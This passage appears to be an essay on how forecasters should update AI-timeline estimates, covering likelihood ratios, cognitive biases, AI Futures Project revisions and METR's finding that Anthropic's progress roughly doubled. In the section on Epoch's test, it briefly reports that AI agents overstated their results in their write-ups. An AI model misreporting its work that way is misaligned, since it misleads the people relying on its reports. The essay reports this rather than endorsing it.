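Calculating the five together raises the forecast only to 21%. The chance of seeing all five is 0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.1⁵ in one case and 0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵ in the other, a ratio of almost exactly 1.5. The ratio is already 1.48 after the first two demonstrations, and even a hundred could not push it above 0.6 / 0.4, because they can only make the forecaster certain that the model is strong.

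New evidence should count for more when it could have turned out differently even with the same model. A success by another company's model, on work that nobody can check automatically, would therefore count for much more than a sixth large program by Opus 4.6. Similarly, if one model fails five tests because it can't plan well, the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Greenblatt also avoids double-counting the effect of AI on research speed. More useful AI speeds up AI research, which brings later milestones closer, but his timeline already assumed that progress would quicken as AI got closer to full automation. After revising the timeline for an agent's ability, he should revise it again for faster research only if the speedup exceeds what he had assumed.

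### Turn a surprise into months

Some forecasters find dates easier to think about than odds. When a result is ahead of a steady trend, the lead converts into time like this:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(result / trend)

A result four times above trend is two doublings ahead, or 7.2 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. If nothing else has changed, a milestone due in December 2029 on that trend moves to about May 2029.

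The shift applies only if the lead carries over to the tasks the milestone requires. Greenblatt expected a fourfold gap between easy-to-verify tasks and METR's but found a twentyfold one. That fivefold miss, his largest, equals 2.3 doublings, or about eight months. A company that wants software with thorough tests may get it eight months sooner, but the date at which AI can choose good research questions might not move.

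An eight-month lead could explain less than half of Greenblatt's revision. For the weaker milestone, his new timeline gives a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by early 2031, a rise of about nine percentage points a year. Moving that curve eight months earlier would add only six or seven points to the 2028 figure, even if the whole lead carried over. His revision was about 15 points. The rest has to come from his other reasons, above all his new belief that progress was getting faster.

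A faster pace brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones, whereas a one-off lead brings them all forward by the same amount. A milestone ten doublings away is 36 months off at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A result two doublings ahead cuts the wait to about 29 months. If the doubling time falls to 2.4 months instead, the wait drops to 24 months. For a milestone twenty doublings away, the lead still shortens the wait by about seven months, but the faster pace shortens it by 24.

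A forecaster can't determine from one surprising result which of these has happened. If the next model falls back to the old trend line, the first result was a lead or a lucky measurement. If the gap above that line keeps widening, the pace has probably changed. Greenblatt was right to give his second surprise in a row more weight than the first, though two models released a few months apart are still a short series.

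### How people misjudge evidence

Psychologists have found that people make consistent errors when they do this kind of arithmetic in their heads. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) showed people the results of spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time. Participants did not know which side the coin favoured, and judged how likely it was to be heads.

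Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Three heads and no tails give odds of 1.5³, or a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails give the same probability, but people were far more confident after three straight heads. Griffin and Tversky concluded that we respond to how extreme the evidence looks and give too little weight to how much of it there is.

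The compiler is one complete and memorable success, like the three straight heads. METR's repeated attempts at a couple of hundred tasks, including the failures, are more like the longer, duller record. A forecaster who finds the compiler much more persuasive than a new point on METR's graph may be making this error.

Striking evidence can also be worth more than people think. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise their beliefs too much when evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. The pattern appeared in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way to revise but are unsure how far, so they make moderate revisions in response to almost any evidence.

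The remedy is to estimate the likelihood ratio before looking at the forecast. A ratio of 1.1 raises a 15% prior to 16%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 64%. Someone who starts at 15% and says "about 25%" both after a polished company video and after a large set of independent trials in which the agent succeeded every time has probably moved too far in the first case and not far enough in the second.

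*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters tended to revise often and by small amounts. Weaker ones tended either to repeat their first judgement or to leave it alone for a long time and then change it a lot.

This does not show that taking smaller steps makes a forecaster more accurate. The frequent revisers also looked up more information, so they had more to respond to. Most tournament questions were resolved within months or a year or two, whereas many AI questions stay open for much longer. A forecaster who spreads the response to strong news over six monthly revisions, to look steady, knows in advance which way the last five will go. That breaks the rule that a forecast should already account for expected evidence.

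A result by Augenblick and Rabin (2021) gives a rough check on whether someone revises their forecasts too much overall. If a forecaster starts at probability p and follows Bayes's rule until the answer is known, the squares of all the revisions should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). From 15%, that is 0.1275. One 15-point move adds 0.0225, so Greenblatt's revision alone is not a sign of overreaction. Someone who moved 15 points every month for a year would reach 0.27, about twice the expected total.

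### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project published several revisions to its forecasts in 2026, so readers can see why its forecasters changed their estimates. Its earliest milestone is the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

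Most of their reasons were measurements. METR had published its larger task set, newly tested models were continuing the fast trend, and both men now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. For a milestone ten doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast 15 months earlier.

Kokotajlo made one further change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his total shift. The effect of his impression is unusually clear here because he wrote down the assumption it changed. Opus 4.6 had also influenced his estimate of the trend, so he relied on the same model to conclude both that AI was improving faster and that it had less far to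 go. Each conclusion may be right, but if Opus 4.6 turned out to be unusual, both would need correcting.

By August the group was also dating the milestone by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and by using AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed but they were somewhat more confident in them. They had come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

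The group also compares events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. A much bigger revision followed in November.

### METR's assessment and the reaction to it

The cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered the whole company's rate of progress and so is more relevant to a timeline than any single demonstration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. They based their finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed on capability scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as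 before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 and adding 1 gives the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

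When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, forecasters should trust the model less as well as change its inputs. Suppose they had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in an alternative that gave the same event a 30% chance. Multiplying gives 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so confidence in the original model should fall to 0.032 / 0.092, or about 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed and also used several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the original model's runs that matched METR's finding gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, but Lifland and colleagues had thought such runs very unlikely.

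The size of the surprise also depends on choices in METR's analysis. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. If 80% of that 1.4 times speed-up came from AI, the effect of AI was about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year, which is about right on the lower estimate but far too low on the higher one.

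METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

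Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, revised his forecast only slightly. He points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and he argues that anyone who now needed a large revision had made a mistake earlier. That is true of people who had seen the estimate and ignored it, but a similar figure from outside inspectors deserves more trust than one from the company. A forecaster who had discounted Anthropic's estimate because of its source could reasonably revise their forecast when METR broadly agreed.

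Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thought some people had gone too far in the other direction. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and noted that small differences in acceleration can move the predicted date a lot when growth is exponential. A single assessment with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 seems more consistent with his spread of dates than with a firm expectation of 2027.

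In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said in advance that he would radically shorten his timeline if AI helped Anthropic's technical staff as much as fitting four hours of work into every hour would. He explained exactly what he meant by that, and thought it very unlikely to be true at the time. Naming the evidence in advance makes it much harder to explain away later, or to panic over something weaker.

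### Evidence against an early date

A month before METR's assessment, Epoch AI tested whether agents can come up with new ideas in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

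This was one test with one target, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. A forecaster might think such a result 80% likely if full automation is coming by the end of 2028, since models still had more than two years to improve, and 95% likely otherwise. The ratio is then 0.84, which lowers a 30% forecast to 27%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from November, when none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

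Epoch's result and METR's are compatible, because an assistant with few good ideas can still speed up a laboratory if it writes code and runs experiments very quickly for people who have ideas. Greenblatt had said in April that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that fast engineers with mediocre judgement would help a great deal. To get from twice the speed to full automation, though, AI would have to supply the judgement too. Epoch's result is the better evidence about how much remains, because Epoch tested judgement more directly than METR did by measuring overall speed.

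Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to a later step in the argument. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones.

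If they are right, agents may become capable sooner without being used sooner. Suppose that hospitals can start using a certain kind of agent only when it is good enough, which a forecaster expects in 2029, and when they have settled who is liable for its errors and retrained their staff, which the forecaster expects in 2032. Use begins at the later date, so a demonstration that brings the first date forward by seven months leaves the forecast for hospitals at 2032, unless better agents also help the hospitals get ready sooner. For a programmer who can start using a new model the day it comes out, the forecast for use moves forward by nearly the full seven months.
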